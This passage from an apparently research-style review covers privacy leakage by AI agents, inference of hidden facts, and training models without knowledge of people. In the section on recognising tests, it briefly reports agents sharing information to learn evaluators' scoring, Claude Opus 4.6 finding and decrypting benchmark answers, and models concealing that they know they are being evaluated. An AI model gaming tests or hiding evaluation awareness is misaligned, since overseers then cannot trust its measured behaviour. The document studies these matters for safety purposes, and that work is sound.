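Each percentage is based on roughly 20 calls. With a sample that small, a measured rate of 81% is compatible with a true rate between about 60% and 92%, so the differences between the models under the standard prompt are weak evidence that the models really differ. The fall for GPT-4o is large enough to take seriously, but Llama's small fall could easily be due to chance. Li and Xu also chose requests that contain something private, so the rates would presumably be lower across all the requests people give agents.

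Their examples are more informative than the percentages. One agent was checking the weather for a cardiology appointment. The weather service needed only the city, but the agent also sent the street address and the nature and time of the appointment. All three models put "couples counseling" and the counsellor's name in the title of a calendar entry that could have read "Appointment". When requesting a day off from a manager, all three wrote that the user had suffered severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs.

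In each case the agent passed on both the request and the reason for it. The email even included a fact about an institution, by linking the user's condition to the employer's staff cuts. A planner with the same habit would tell the coating component why the firm needs a cheap product, although the component needs only the cost limit.

These models date from 2024, but newer ones behave much the same way when nobody tells them otherwise. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.7-Code and Qwen3.7-Plus on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. Without protection, the models released data without authority in about 80% of cases and completed 96% of the tasks. The paper defines unauthorized release broadly, to include facts that might help with the task but that the agent should have asked the user about first, such as a phone number copied from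 a stored profile into a hotel booking.

A privacy instruction worked far better on these models than on the ones Li and Xu tested. It cut unauthorised release to 0–8%, depending on the model and the type of task, but the share of tasks completed fell to 48–87%. The newer models can evidently withhold information when told to, but they also seem to withhold some of what the tool needs. If a coating firm told its planner not to mention regulators, the planner might also leave out the limit on silver release.

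Agents also carry information from one tool to the next. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to take a payment date and amount from a transaction record and email them to an auditor. The tool that reads the record returns all of it, including the card number and security code, and the agent forwards fields that the user never mentioned. Lin and colleagues define the over-exposed data, O, as

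O = (T − (I ∪ N)) ∩ R

Here T is everything the agent transmits, I is what the user intended to share, N is what the task needs, and R is what the agent retrieved. In the example, the card number counts as over-exposed because it is in T and R but not in I or N, while the payment date does not because it is in I.

Lin and colleagues ran this kind of test on five existing agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and Nous Research's Hermes Agent. They used tools modelled on real ones and followed paths from a tool that reads private data to one that sends data outside. Of the 2,337 paths the agents completed, 759 (32%) over-exposed data. A path counted if any of five differently worded requests produced a leak, so the rate for single runs is lower, at 26%. In the runs that leaked, about 80% of the fields the agents transmitted were neither intended nor necessary.

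All five agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the differences between them came from the surrounding software. Claude Code over-exposed data in 12% of runs and Codex in 34%. The kind of work made an even bigger difference, with a rate of 42% for tasks on social platforms and 5% for data management and analysis, which is probably the closest of the four categories to technical work.

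These figures leave out data passed between components inside the system. Lin and colleagues counted data only when it reached a third party, such as the recipient of an email, and treated components that work solely for the user as part of the same trusted group. By that standard, a planner could copy the whole customer file into the coating component's brief and none of that data would count. But the cause they identified can also operate inside a system. If the planner looks up an old peel test and gets back the full project record, it may pass the sales team's notes to the chemistry component along with the test.

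Arguments and results deserve this attention because *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that they supply most of the evidence an observer can use to infer facts about a user.

### Adding agents adds recipients

A restricted component would join a system that may already have several agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, tested what happens to private facts when the arrangement of agents changes but the task stays the same. They ran 485 of El Yagoubi and colleagues' scenarios in six arrangements, tracking one protected fact in each scenario. The main experiment used the open model Qwen3-32B and the LangGraph framework.

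| Arrangement | Agents | Attack-free runs in which the fact reached an added agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator with one worker | 2 | 0% |
| Coordinator with six workers | 7 | 35.3% |
| All agents linked to one another | 4 | 45.6% |
| All agents linked to one another | 7 | 44.1% |
| All agents linked to one another | 10 | 44.7% |
| Two-level hierarchy | 7 | 49.9% |

Under the strongest attacks, the figure for the hierarchy rose slightly, to 52.2%. The arrangement strongly affected who received a leaked fact, but the share of scenarios with a leak in any channel stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% across all arrangements and levels of attack.

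The zero in the first row is true by definition, because the two-agent arrangement has no added agents for a fact to reach. Ogundoyin and Ikram also gave the added agents no permission to see the protected fact, so each time it reached one of them counted as a violation, whether or not that agent could have used the information. They report that the fact reached some unauthorised recipient in 84–86% of scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with their finding of a leak in any channel in only 61–63%, because by their definitions the second group should include all of the first. The contrast between arrangements doesn't depend on the 84–86% figure, and it is large enough to be convincing.

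The number of agents made almost no difference when all were linked to one another. How information travelled between them mattered more. In the hierarchy, some added agents were direct neighbours of the agent that first accessed the fact, while others could receive it only through an intermediary. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared LangGraph with AutoGen, a framework in which agents pass information along in successive messages. With AutoGen, the fact reached an added agent in 34.0% of runs when one was a direct neighbour, but in 2.8% when every route went through an intermediary. With LangGraph, which keeps a shared record that agents downstream can read, the figures were 55.9% with a direct neighbour and 60.3% through an intermediary.

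This suggests a simple precaution: a firm could put another agent between its restricted component and the planner that reads its email, since the retelling would lose many details. This would give little protection if all the agents could read the same shared record. Ogundoyin and Ikram caution that the frameworks also differ in other ways, such as how they schedule work, so the shared record may not be the whole explanation.

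Applying any of these averages to a particular product would be risky. In a wider comparison of eight frameworks, all using the same model and prompts, leakage ranged from 0.3% with Google's framework to 43% with AutoGen. Some low rates may reflect inaccuracy rather than discretion. With LlamaIndex, which seldom leaked, only 36% of the checkable values that agents produced were correct, so an agent might have given a made-up account number instead of revealing the real one. Leakage also varied by model. Across the larger arrangements in LangGraph, the fact reached an added agent in 57–66% of runs with GPT-5-mini and in 9–12% with Gemini-3.7-Flash.

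### Why agents over-share

Developers train and select agents mainly for finishing tasks. Leaving out a fact that the recipient needs can make a task fail, while including an unnecessary one usually has no consequence for the agent. Li and Xu attribute what they observed to this imbalance. Agent software also commonly tells planners to write self-contained briefs, which encourages them to include more facts.

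*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this explanation. It tested office agents, measuring how much necessary information each one conveyed and how much sensitive information it disclosed. The two tended to rise together, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed sensitive information in the fewest cases, 15.8%, but conveyed only about half of what the recipients needed. But GPT-5 conveyed 93% of the necessary information and disclosed something sensitive in 28% of cases, while Grok-3 conveyed only slightly more and disclosed something sensitive in 51%. Some models evidently judge relevance better than others, so usefulness doesn't fully explain over-sharing.

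Tool design adds to the problem. Many tools have fields called "notes", "query" or "context" that accept any text, and an agent may fill a field just because it is empty. Fu and Fu cite a survey of 2,344 tool specifications for OpenAI's custom chatbots, which found at least one such loosely defined text field in 36.9% of them. Tools that return whole records also contribute, because the agent has to pick out the relevant part itself, and copying everything is easier than deciding what to leave out.

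Agents also seem less guarded with recipients they regard as insiders. El Yagoubi and colleagues concluded that agents treat a tool's input fields as part of their own workspace, when they should treat them as a boundary. Fu and colleagues found that agents generally disclosed less to people outside a company than to people inside it. A planner would probably regard a restricted component as an insider. But agents also disclosed less in messages from managers to staff than in reports to superiors, and a planner's brief is more like a message from a manager.

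A recipient can prompt over-sharing by asking questions. In a separate analysis, Ogundoyin and Ikram scripted conversations of up to 20 turns, using different kinds of turn such as handing over work, explaining a decision and asking for confirmation. Agents disclosed the protected fact in 26% of the turns that asked for confirmation, compared with less than 3% of every other kind. Of the 311 first disclosures, 188 occurred between the first and third turns. A component that knows little about people may need to ask what a brief means, and a planner that answers helpfully could supply the facts that developers left out of the component's training.

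### Goals, institutions and evaluation

The rates above mostly count personal fields in office work. A patient's diagnosis is central to an insurance claim, so an agent handling the claim sees it and has many chances to repeat it. A request for a chemical design might give a planner fewer such chances. The low rate that Lin and colleagues found for data management and analysis also suggests this, although their tasks were not scientific. But strategic knowledge often looks harmless. Even a planner well trained to withhold private details such as social security numbers has no obvious reason to withhold the month in which a committee meets.

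A few researchers have included institutional information in their counts. Fu and colleagues designed 125 office tasks involving matters such as unpublished drafts and the lowest price a company would accept in a negotiation. Each task typically contained four necessary and four sensitive pieces of information. Agents disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8–50.9% of cases, depending on the model. Negotiating limits are strategic knowledge because they show what an institution wants and how far it will go. However, the figures do not separate disclosures of this kind from disclosures of personal data, and most of the models date from 2024 or 2025. The researchers checked only the agent's final message or action, and did not cover briefs between agents. A language model judged what counted as a disclosure and agreed with human judges 83–91% of the time.

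There is less evidence on the most capable current models. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in simulated companies with working copies of products such as Salesforce and Slack. The agent tried to send sensitive data to the wrong audience in 249 (11%) of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer. The data included patient identifiers and a confidential score for the risk that a customer would not renew its contract. That score closely resembles what the coating firm knows about the hospital group.

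The 11% result shows that over-sharing persists in the newest models, but it does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. Each of the 41 tasks contained something that could lead an agent into misconduct, which would tend to raise the rate. But many tasks tested for other kinds of misconduct, such as false claims about finished work, and may have given agents little chance to disclose anything, which would lower it. The benchmark also runs on a commercial product, Era by Eon, though code and human reviewers did the grading without a language model.

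No known study has measured how often agents tell each other about tests, reviewers or monitoring during routine work, but they can do so. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had shared information during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently to learn how the evaluators scored them. A serious incident like this is little guide to how often a planner would mention a reviewer in passing, though a restricted component could learn about the reviewer from a single remark.

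Ogundoyin and Ikram give the most relevant figures for strategic knowledge in a breakdown of what Gemini-3.7-Flash passed to added agents in the seven-agent hierarchy. They examined this model because it had the lowest overall rate of the four they compared. It forwarded structured identifiers, such as social security and account numbers, in at most 3.7% of cases, but confidential strategy in 27.6%, internal notes in 36.4% and criminal histories in 63.6%. Ogundoyin and Ikram warn against treating this as a general property of models, and the breakdown covers only one model in one arrangement. If other planners behave similarly, a firm could not infer from a good privacy score that its planner withholds strategy. The planner might remove the purchasing manager's phone number from the coating request but leave in the committee's objection to the price.

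## How much can the recipient work out from what is not stated?

Leak rates count facts that the sender wrote down, either in the original words or in a paraphrase. A recipient can also combine a message with what it already knows and infer facts that nobody sent. Li and Xu give the example of a user who asks an assistant about next Thursday's weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's name and street address, although the service needs only the city. The agent doesn't mention cancer, but a recipient that knows what the hospital treats can guess that the user is ill.

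The guess could be wrong, because the weather service receives only the location, which would be the same if the user worked at the hospital or was visiting a relative. The guess also requires information about the hospital, and a service without it would have only an address.

Ordinary privacy filters miss this kind of leak because they look for patterns such as phone numbers, and a hospital's name has no pattern that marks it as medical. Li and Xu's software uses a list of sensitive facilities and a few rules about professions, so that "bankruptcy attorney" counts as financial information. This catches only the inferences its designers thought of. Their scoring system also gives inferred goals and plans half the weight of health information. That ranking makes sense for a patient, but the coating firm's goals are the information meant to be kept from a restricted component.

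### Guessing facts about a writer

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) measured how well language models guess personal attributes from ordinary writing. They collected 520 public Reddit profiles and asked nine models for attributes such as the writer's age, income, occupation and location. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where this unusual manoeuvre is common.

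The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, labelled the profiles by hand, and scored only the labels they were fairly certain of. The 85.5% is therefore how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human when the text contained clues about its writer, and arbitrary text would contain fewer.

Some of these writers had stated their age or city. To test GPT-4 without such statements, the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes names, places, dates and numbers. Accuracy on the easiest labels, which the text often stated directly, fell from 85% to 44%. On the hardest labels it fell only from 69% to 62%, though there were at most 20 of these. GPT-4 still guessed the writer's location correctly 55% of the time, down from 86%.

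A reader that can ask questions can work out more. Staab and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a hidden instruction to find out where its conversation partner lived, and their age and sex. The partners were simulated users told not to reveal any of this. Over 224 conversations, GPT-4 guessed correctly 59% of the time. The coating component would have no such instruction, but its ordinary questions about an unclear brief could also lead the planner to reveal clues without recognising them.

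### Identifying the writer

By 2026, AI agents could often work out a person's name from clues. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to an agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had never tried to hide their identities, so the agent would probably do worse on people who had.

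Lermen and colleagues ran a smaller test that is closer to technical work. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI in their research, and the team ran its agent on the 33 who had talked about past projects. With no answer key, they checked the matches themselves and judged that the agent had identified nine scientists correctly and two wrongly. The result still suggests that a description of technical work can reveal who did it, if few people have done anything similar. An unusual set of requirements for a coating might reveal a particular manufacturer in the same way.

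Several clues together can also identify someone, even when each reveals little by itself. In another experiment, the researchers split the comments of each of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles, one from a large film forum and one from smaller ones, and used a system of language models to match them. They set its confidence threshold so that 90% of its matches would be right. It matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common, but 48.1% of those with ten or more, since a particular combination of ten films may be unique to one user.

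When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, increasing the pool from 1,000 accounts to 89,000 reduced the share of correct matches only from 68% to 55%. A component guessing which hospital group wanted a coating would have far fewer candidates to consider, provided that it knew of any hospital groups.

AI models also leave traces in what they write. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) describes classifiers that learned to recognise which model wrote a piece of C code. They were up to 97.56% accurate at distinguishing two models of the same family, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and up to 95.40% accurate at choosing among several models. A component with similar skill could tell which model had briefed it, or notice when a different one took over. It would first need examples labelled with their source, which a shared memory might provide if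 it records the author of each note.

### Recognising a test

Someone's purpose in sending a message is harder to check than their age or location, because it is seldom recorded. Tests of AI models are a useful exception, since researchers know which conversations were tests and which came from real use. Knowledge of whether a system is being tested also counts as strategic knowledge, because it concerns the system's own situation.

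*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) credits Needham and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real conversations. Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which were tests. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools.

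Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models, most of them newer, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. The most recent models in the comparison date from March 2026.

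The clearest cue came in a task that asked for a spreadsheet of a business's profits and losses and added, "We will also grade your final message." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took this as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 noticed the same sentence but classified the task as practical, reasoning that people review real work too.

Style was another cue. For four of the six models that Li and colleagues studied most closely, the most effective set of questions included one about spontaneous phrasing, informal tone and follow-ups that react to earlier answers. The assistant's style also affected the models' judgments. Every model rated real coding sessions as most realistic when the assistant was Claude Opus 4.5. The assistant's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, though it had nothing to do with whether the session was a test.

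These cues could mislead a restricted component. A planner's brief is usually polished and complete, with explicit success criteria and little of the back-and-forth of a human conversation. A component that had learned to associate these features with tests might wrongly conclude that most of its work was a test, and this belief could affect its behaviour as much as a true one would.

Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper bound on what models would notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly. The mix of transcripts may also have made the task easier. Transcripts of agents using tools made up 24% of the tests but 44% of the real conversations, so a model could do somewhat better than chance just by recognising the type of work.

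There is separate evidence that models notice tests without being asked. Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, a model it released in 2026, and says the model does not always state this awareness. Its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 found that the model mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models had. The Decoder describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 went through a list of known benchmarks until it identified the one it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. Doing this required detailed knowledge of how people test AI, which a restricted component's developers would presumably try to leave out.

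### A search that found no reconstruction

Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for cases in systems of AI agents where a protected fact could be inferred from text that did not disclose it, even in paraphrase, but could not confirm any. They had a language model judge whether a reader could recover the fact from the text of one channel, from two channels together, and from everything that two agents had seen.

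| Evidence available | Cases | Flagged by the judge | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 2,954 | 22 | 0 |
| Two channels | 3,195 | 25 | 0 |
| Two agents' views | 172,949 | 503 | 0 |

The researchers checked all 550 flagged cases by hand. In most of the single-channel cases, the judge had picked a decoy instead of the true value. When it flagged two channels, both typically contained the same wrong value. Among the pairs of agents, 443 cases contained no evidence of the true value. In the other 60, one agent had already seen the full value, so there was nothing to reconstruct.

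The total of 179,098 cases makes the evidence look stronger than it is. About 97% of the cases are pairs of agents, and all the cases come from at most 485 scenarios, so many of them share most of their text. The manual check also covered only the flagged cases, so it could not have found a real reconstruction that the judge overlooked.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also tested whether a protected fact could show in an agent's behaviour without appearing in its words. They compared 244 pairs of runs that differed only in the protected value, using 33 features of the agent's activity, such as how many tool calls it made. A classifier did no better than chance after one turn or twenty. It reached 56.6% accuracy after five turns, which the researchers attributed to flaws in how they had built the pairs, such as always generating one version before the other.

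Most first disclosures in the scripted conversations came by the third turn, so disclosures did not build up steadily over longer exchanges either. Across all seven channels, 43 of the 339 first disclosures came between the third and tenth turns and 66 between the tenth and twentieth. On this evidence, a firm that limited its planner and its coating component to a few exchanges would prevent only a minority of direct disclosures.

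However, the timing of first disclosures may depend a lot on when the script included requests to confirm a particular value, because about 85% of them came in those turns. These turns also suggest how a component could combine inference with disclosure. If it had narrowed the purpose of an order to two possibilities, it could ask the planner whether the first was correct, and a helpful planner might tell it.

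The early peak is consistent with Lermen and colleagues' finding that clues add up. Ogundoyin and Ikram tracked one fact per scenario, and an agent can disclose a fact for the first time only once. The film experiment measured how many weak clues it takes to identify someone, and each new clue can help even when none of them contains the answer.

### Combining harmless answers

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that agents can assemble a secret from separate messages. The researchers divided information among several agents so that none held the secret, then had another agent question them. In one example, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second knows what each customer bought, and the third has insurance claims. Their combined answers show that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol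 test but has no diagnosed heart condition. The questioner concludes that John is privately checking for heart trouble.

The questioner recovered the secret in up to 70% of cases when the other agents only reasoned step by step before answering. Two of the three models that Patil and colleagues tested in the answering role refused only 31–39% of the sensitive questions. These low refusal rates are understandable because each question looked harmless to the agent that received it.

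The success rate was higher because the researchers built every secret to follow from the pieces and gave the questioner a correct plan for collecting them. They did this to estimate how much could leak when planning was not an obstacle. A coating component would have no such plan, so it would have to recognise for itself that a price limit in one job and a delivery date in another were related.

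Patil and colleagues had more success when the answering agents tried to work out what the questioner already knew and what it wanted. The agents then refused 89–97% of sensitive questions, but success on legitimate requests fell from 64–76% to 53–62%. In a second method, the agents shared their records of past questions and voted, and any one agent could block an answer by objecting. This stopped 86–90% of sensitive questions, while 66–70% of legitimate requests still succeeded. Both methods need agents that can reason about someone else's intentions, so a planner could use them to protect a restricted component, but the component could not easily use them itself.

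### Why the results differ

One likely explanation is how Ogundoyin and Ikram built their scenarios. They made each matched pair by changing only the protected value. In one pair, the values were 63000 and 75267. If the scenario fits both numbers equally well, no reader, however capable, can tell from it which is correct, and only something the agent wrote could reveal the answer.

Real attributes are different because they affect what people write. Someone who lives in Melbourne complains about hook turns, and a cancer patient asks about the weather near a cancer hospital. Staab and colleagues' models could infer the attributes from such writing. Patil and colleagues deliberately created the connection in their experiment.

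| Study | What the guesser had to find | Link between the answer and the text |
|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | Attributes of real writers | Natural, and clear enough for human labellers |
| Lermen and colleagues | Identities of real writers | Natural |
| Li and colleagues | Whether a conversation was a test | Natural, partly through style |
| Patil and colleagues | A secret split between agents | Built in by the researchers |
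| Ogundoyin and Ikram | A protected value in an office task | Often absent |

This explanation doesn't cover all of Ogundoyin and Ikram's data. Their protected facts also included diagnoses, legal strategies and internal notes, which would normally be connected to the text around them. For instance, a reader can infer a lot about a diagnosis from a list of medicines. Such facts made up about a quarter of the occurrences the researchers examined in the scenarios set aside for developing their privacy filter, and the rest were mostly names, identifiers and amounts. The totals for the reconstruction tests aren't broken down by type of fact, so unconnected values probably account for much of the null result but perhaps not all of it.

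The studies also defined success differently. Staab and colleagues accepted an income bracket as a correct answer, while Ogundoyin and Ikram required the protected value or something equivalent to it. They rejected two flagged cases because the text matched only the general topic. This was correct by their definition, but learning the general topic still helps a reader narrow the possibilities. They also counted any recognisable paraphrase as a disclosure, which removed the most revealing text before they searched for inferences.

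The model doing the guessing may also have affected the results. Ogundoyin and Ikram's judge was Mistral-Small-24B, a fairly small model, while Lermen and colleagues used leading models, some with web search. In Staab and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose from 51% for the smallest version of Llama 2 to 66% for the largest and 85.5% for GPT-4. A stronger judge could have found connections that Mistral missed, though no judge could have recovered a random account number from unrelated text.

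A reader can partly infer the purpose of a technical request from requirements such as the 30 days or the low price, because the purpose shapes them. In this respect, the purpose is more like a home city than an account number. But many buyers want a low price, so a reader cannot tell from the price alone whether this one has turned the firm down before.

An experiment could measure this directly by having a planner write specifications for the same coating on behalf of buyers with different aims, then asking a recipient to match each specification to the right aim. Each buyer's aim would influence the planner's choices, which would preserve the natural connection between aim and specification. Changing the buyer's name in a finished brief, as in a matched pair, would remove the connection the experiment was meant to study.

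### Guessers that have not read about people

All the language models in these experiments learned from human writing, and much of their success came from knowing facts about the world. Staab and colleagues' difficulty ratings offer some evidence of this. At the fourth of their five levels, human labellers often had to look something up, such as where people sell a certain drink, but needed less reasoning than at the third. GPT-4 was right 84% of the time at the fourth level and 78% at the third. A component that had never read about cities or local customs would lack this advantage.

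The smallest Llama 2 model's 51% score is not a reasonable estimate for such a component, because Llama also learned from human text and because a blind guess is often right for attributes with few possible values, such as sex. No known study has given these tasks to a model whose developers filtered people and institutions out of its training data.

Some kinds of inference need little or no knowledge of people. Patil and colleagues' questioner mostly matched customer numbers across tables, which any component with good general reasoning could do. It needed knowledge of people only at the end, to see why someone might buy a blood pressure monitor without having a diagnosis. The classifiers that identified who wrote a piece of code used statistical regularities and labelled examples, without any understanding of who had built the models or why.

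Technical knowledge can also reveal what a product is for. Suppose the coating request gives a temperature of 37°C, a salt solution similar to urine and a silicone tube a few millimetres wide. A component trained on chemistry and material properties could infer that the tube goes inside a warm body, and if its training included medical devices, it could probably name the catheter. To prevent this, developers would have to leave out the conditions the coating has to withstand. The inference is mostly harmless in itself, but it could be a first step towards working out who buys catheters.

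To recognise a test, a component seems to need the idea that someone might want to test an AI system. Without that idea, it could still learn a cruder distinction from experience. If briefs that mention grading never lead to follow-up questions about its designs, it could come to expect no questions after such briefs without knowing what an evaluation is. Shared memory would make such patterns easier to learn, because the component could compare many jobs.

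The same could happen with the purchasing committee. Suppose the firm asks for a cheaper coating every February, shortly before the committee meets. A component with several years of work records could learn to predict the request without being told that the committee existed. It would then be predicting the effects of a human decision, which requires a very limited model of people, of the kind its developers had tried to leave out. It would have no information about why the request came or how to influence the committee unless a later brief explained what the pattern meant.

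## Can a component trained without knowledge of people use what it is told?

How much a brief explaining the purchasing committee would help the coating component depends on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task or an idea from the text it is given, without further training.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that a model's ability to use what it is told undermines attempts to control it through unlearning, a family of methods for making a trained model forget something. A user can put the forgotten knowledge back in the prompt.

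Their illustration starts from six basic features, which they call axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. A model combines these into concepts. Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model keeps "cat", "big" and "striped", because it uses them for other animals. A user can then describe a big striped cat under any name, and the model can reason about tigers again.

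The argument applies equally to a model that was never trained on the material, because perfect unlearning would produce the same model. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers would also have to filter the model's inputs and outputs, and expect this filtering to be imperfect too.

They ran no experiments, and their argument works only if the axioms survive. A planner could describe a purchasing committee to a chemistry model as a process that receives designs with prices and returns "accept" or "reject". The component would probably have the concepts it needs to understand this, since chemists also choose between candidates by a numerical criterion. It might not have the concepts needed to understand "reassure", which involves worry, trust and the wish to avoid blame. The planner could define those words too, but mostly in terms of other states of mind, so the component would eventually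 need a concept from its training.

### Questions with the answer supplied

The closest experiment concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Some learned from ordinary text, and others from text without "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons.

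To build the filter, the researchers had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 scientific documents on these subjects. The stronger version of the filter dropped every training document that contained two or more of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a final stage that used more specialised text. A weaker version added a small classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents, and removed 4.96% there. Both versions deliberately removed too much, including some ordinary biology. Every model still trained on 550 billion tokens.

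On the standard multiple-choice test of what the models knew, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, when guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one. In another version, where models rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general ability on tests of 53 academic subjects, everyday physical reasoning and reading comprehension.

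The researchers then tested whether the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. An expert was meant to know the answer, while a non-expert was meant to find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did poorly from memory, but they did well when the abstract was in their context, as did the unfiltered model.

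A training method called circuit breaking blocked much of this use. It adds small sets of extra weights at several layers of a finished model and trains them to keep the model's internal activity the same on harmless text. On text about the unwanted subject, they are trained to move the activity in directions unrelated to the original ones, which scrambles the model's processing of that text. Filtered models with circuit breaking tended not to give the correct answer even when the abstract contained it. Someone who can train the model further can undo the protection.

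Circuit breaking might be awkward to use on a restricted component. The developers would have to collect text about people's wishes and motives, and the component would then process such text badly wherever it appeared. In the coating request, for example, scrambling the mention of the regulator could also scramble the silver limit in the same sentence.

O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if a model can use what it reads, a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. Developers of a restricted component could similarly supply a fact about people only for the job that requires it.

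### From stated facts to a working model of people

The open-book result very likely carries over to plain facts about people. If the brief gives March as the date of the decision, a component that can read English can report the month, even if it knows nothing about committees. But the questions were designed to be easy with the abstract available. Answering them required careful reading but little understanding of virology, and the filtered models had been trained on a great deal of other science.

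Writing a summary that reassures the committee is much harder. The component would need to know roughly how the members would react to claims that the brief never mentions. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a skill closer to this one. Experts wrote 500 contexts full of material that models were very unlikely to have seen in training, such as the laws and court cases of an invented country or the manual for a new product. They also wrote 1,899 tasks that depended on this material. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. In a check without the contexts, the success rate was below 1%, so nearly all of the success came from what the models had just read.

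These scores understate how much the models learned, because a solution counted only if it met every criterion for its task, and tasks averaged about 17 criteria. All ten models date from 2025, and current models are much more capable.

Models did worst, at 11.8% on average, when they had to discover a pattern in data or work inside a simulated environment. They did better when the context stated the rules. Within law, every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved applying written regulations, but they did much worse at giving legal advice, which requires judgement about the parties and the evidence. For Qwen 3 Max, the gap was more than 25 percentage points. A restricted component would probably find the same things easy and hard. It could follow a stated rule, such as that the committee rejects any coating above a certain price, well before it could judge what would persuade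 the committee.

Missing information explains few of the failures. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements in these tasks to the task or its context, where most were stated explicitly. Twelve methods for helping models learn from context gave limited gains over supplying the full text. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 ignored something in the context in more than half of its failures and misapplied something in more than 60%.

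All of these models already had extensive knowledge of law, business and human behaviour before they were given text about the invented country. A better comparison for a restricted component would be a model given tasks in a whole field missing from its training. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one in *Introducing talkie*. Their 13-billion-parameter model, talkie, was trained on English text published before 1931, which covered people at length but not digital computers. They gave models of this kind a few short Python programs as examples, then asked for new ones and allowed 100 attempts at each problem.

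The models solved far fewer problems than matching models trained on the modern web. Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to an example. In the most impressive case, talkie saw a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a hint that talkie understood inverse functions. Performance improved slowly with model size.

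In the coating job, the planner might attach three summaries that earlier committees approved. The component could write a fourth by swapping in the new test results and price, without knowledge of why the originals had worked, and the committee might well like it. If the members' main worry then moved from price to safety, the component would have little basis for changing its approach. The explanatory notes that raise usable information for a limited reader would help only to the extent that the component could apply them to cases they didn't cover.

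No known study has measured how well a component trained without knowledge of people can use such knowledge when it is told. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes 405 tasks that may be a suitable test, in which models learn from everyday messages, fragmentary notes and records of behaviour. Comparing an ordinary model on these tasks with one that had read little about people would show how much of the skill depends on background knowledge.

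### What developers have left out of training so far

No developer is known to have trained a general language model on text that leaves out people. The published attempts remove narrower subjects. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of the subject fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. They suggest also removing research that describes how AI systems could scheme or deceive, which would bring the method closer to filtering strategic knowledge. They left open how much of the removed knowledge a prompt could restore.

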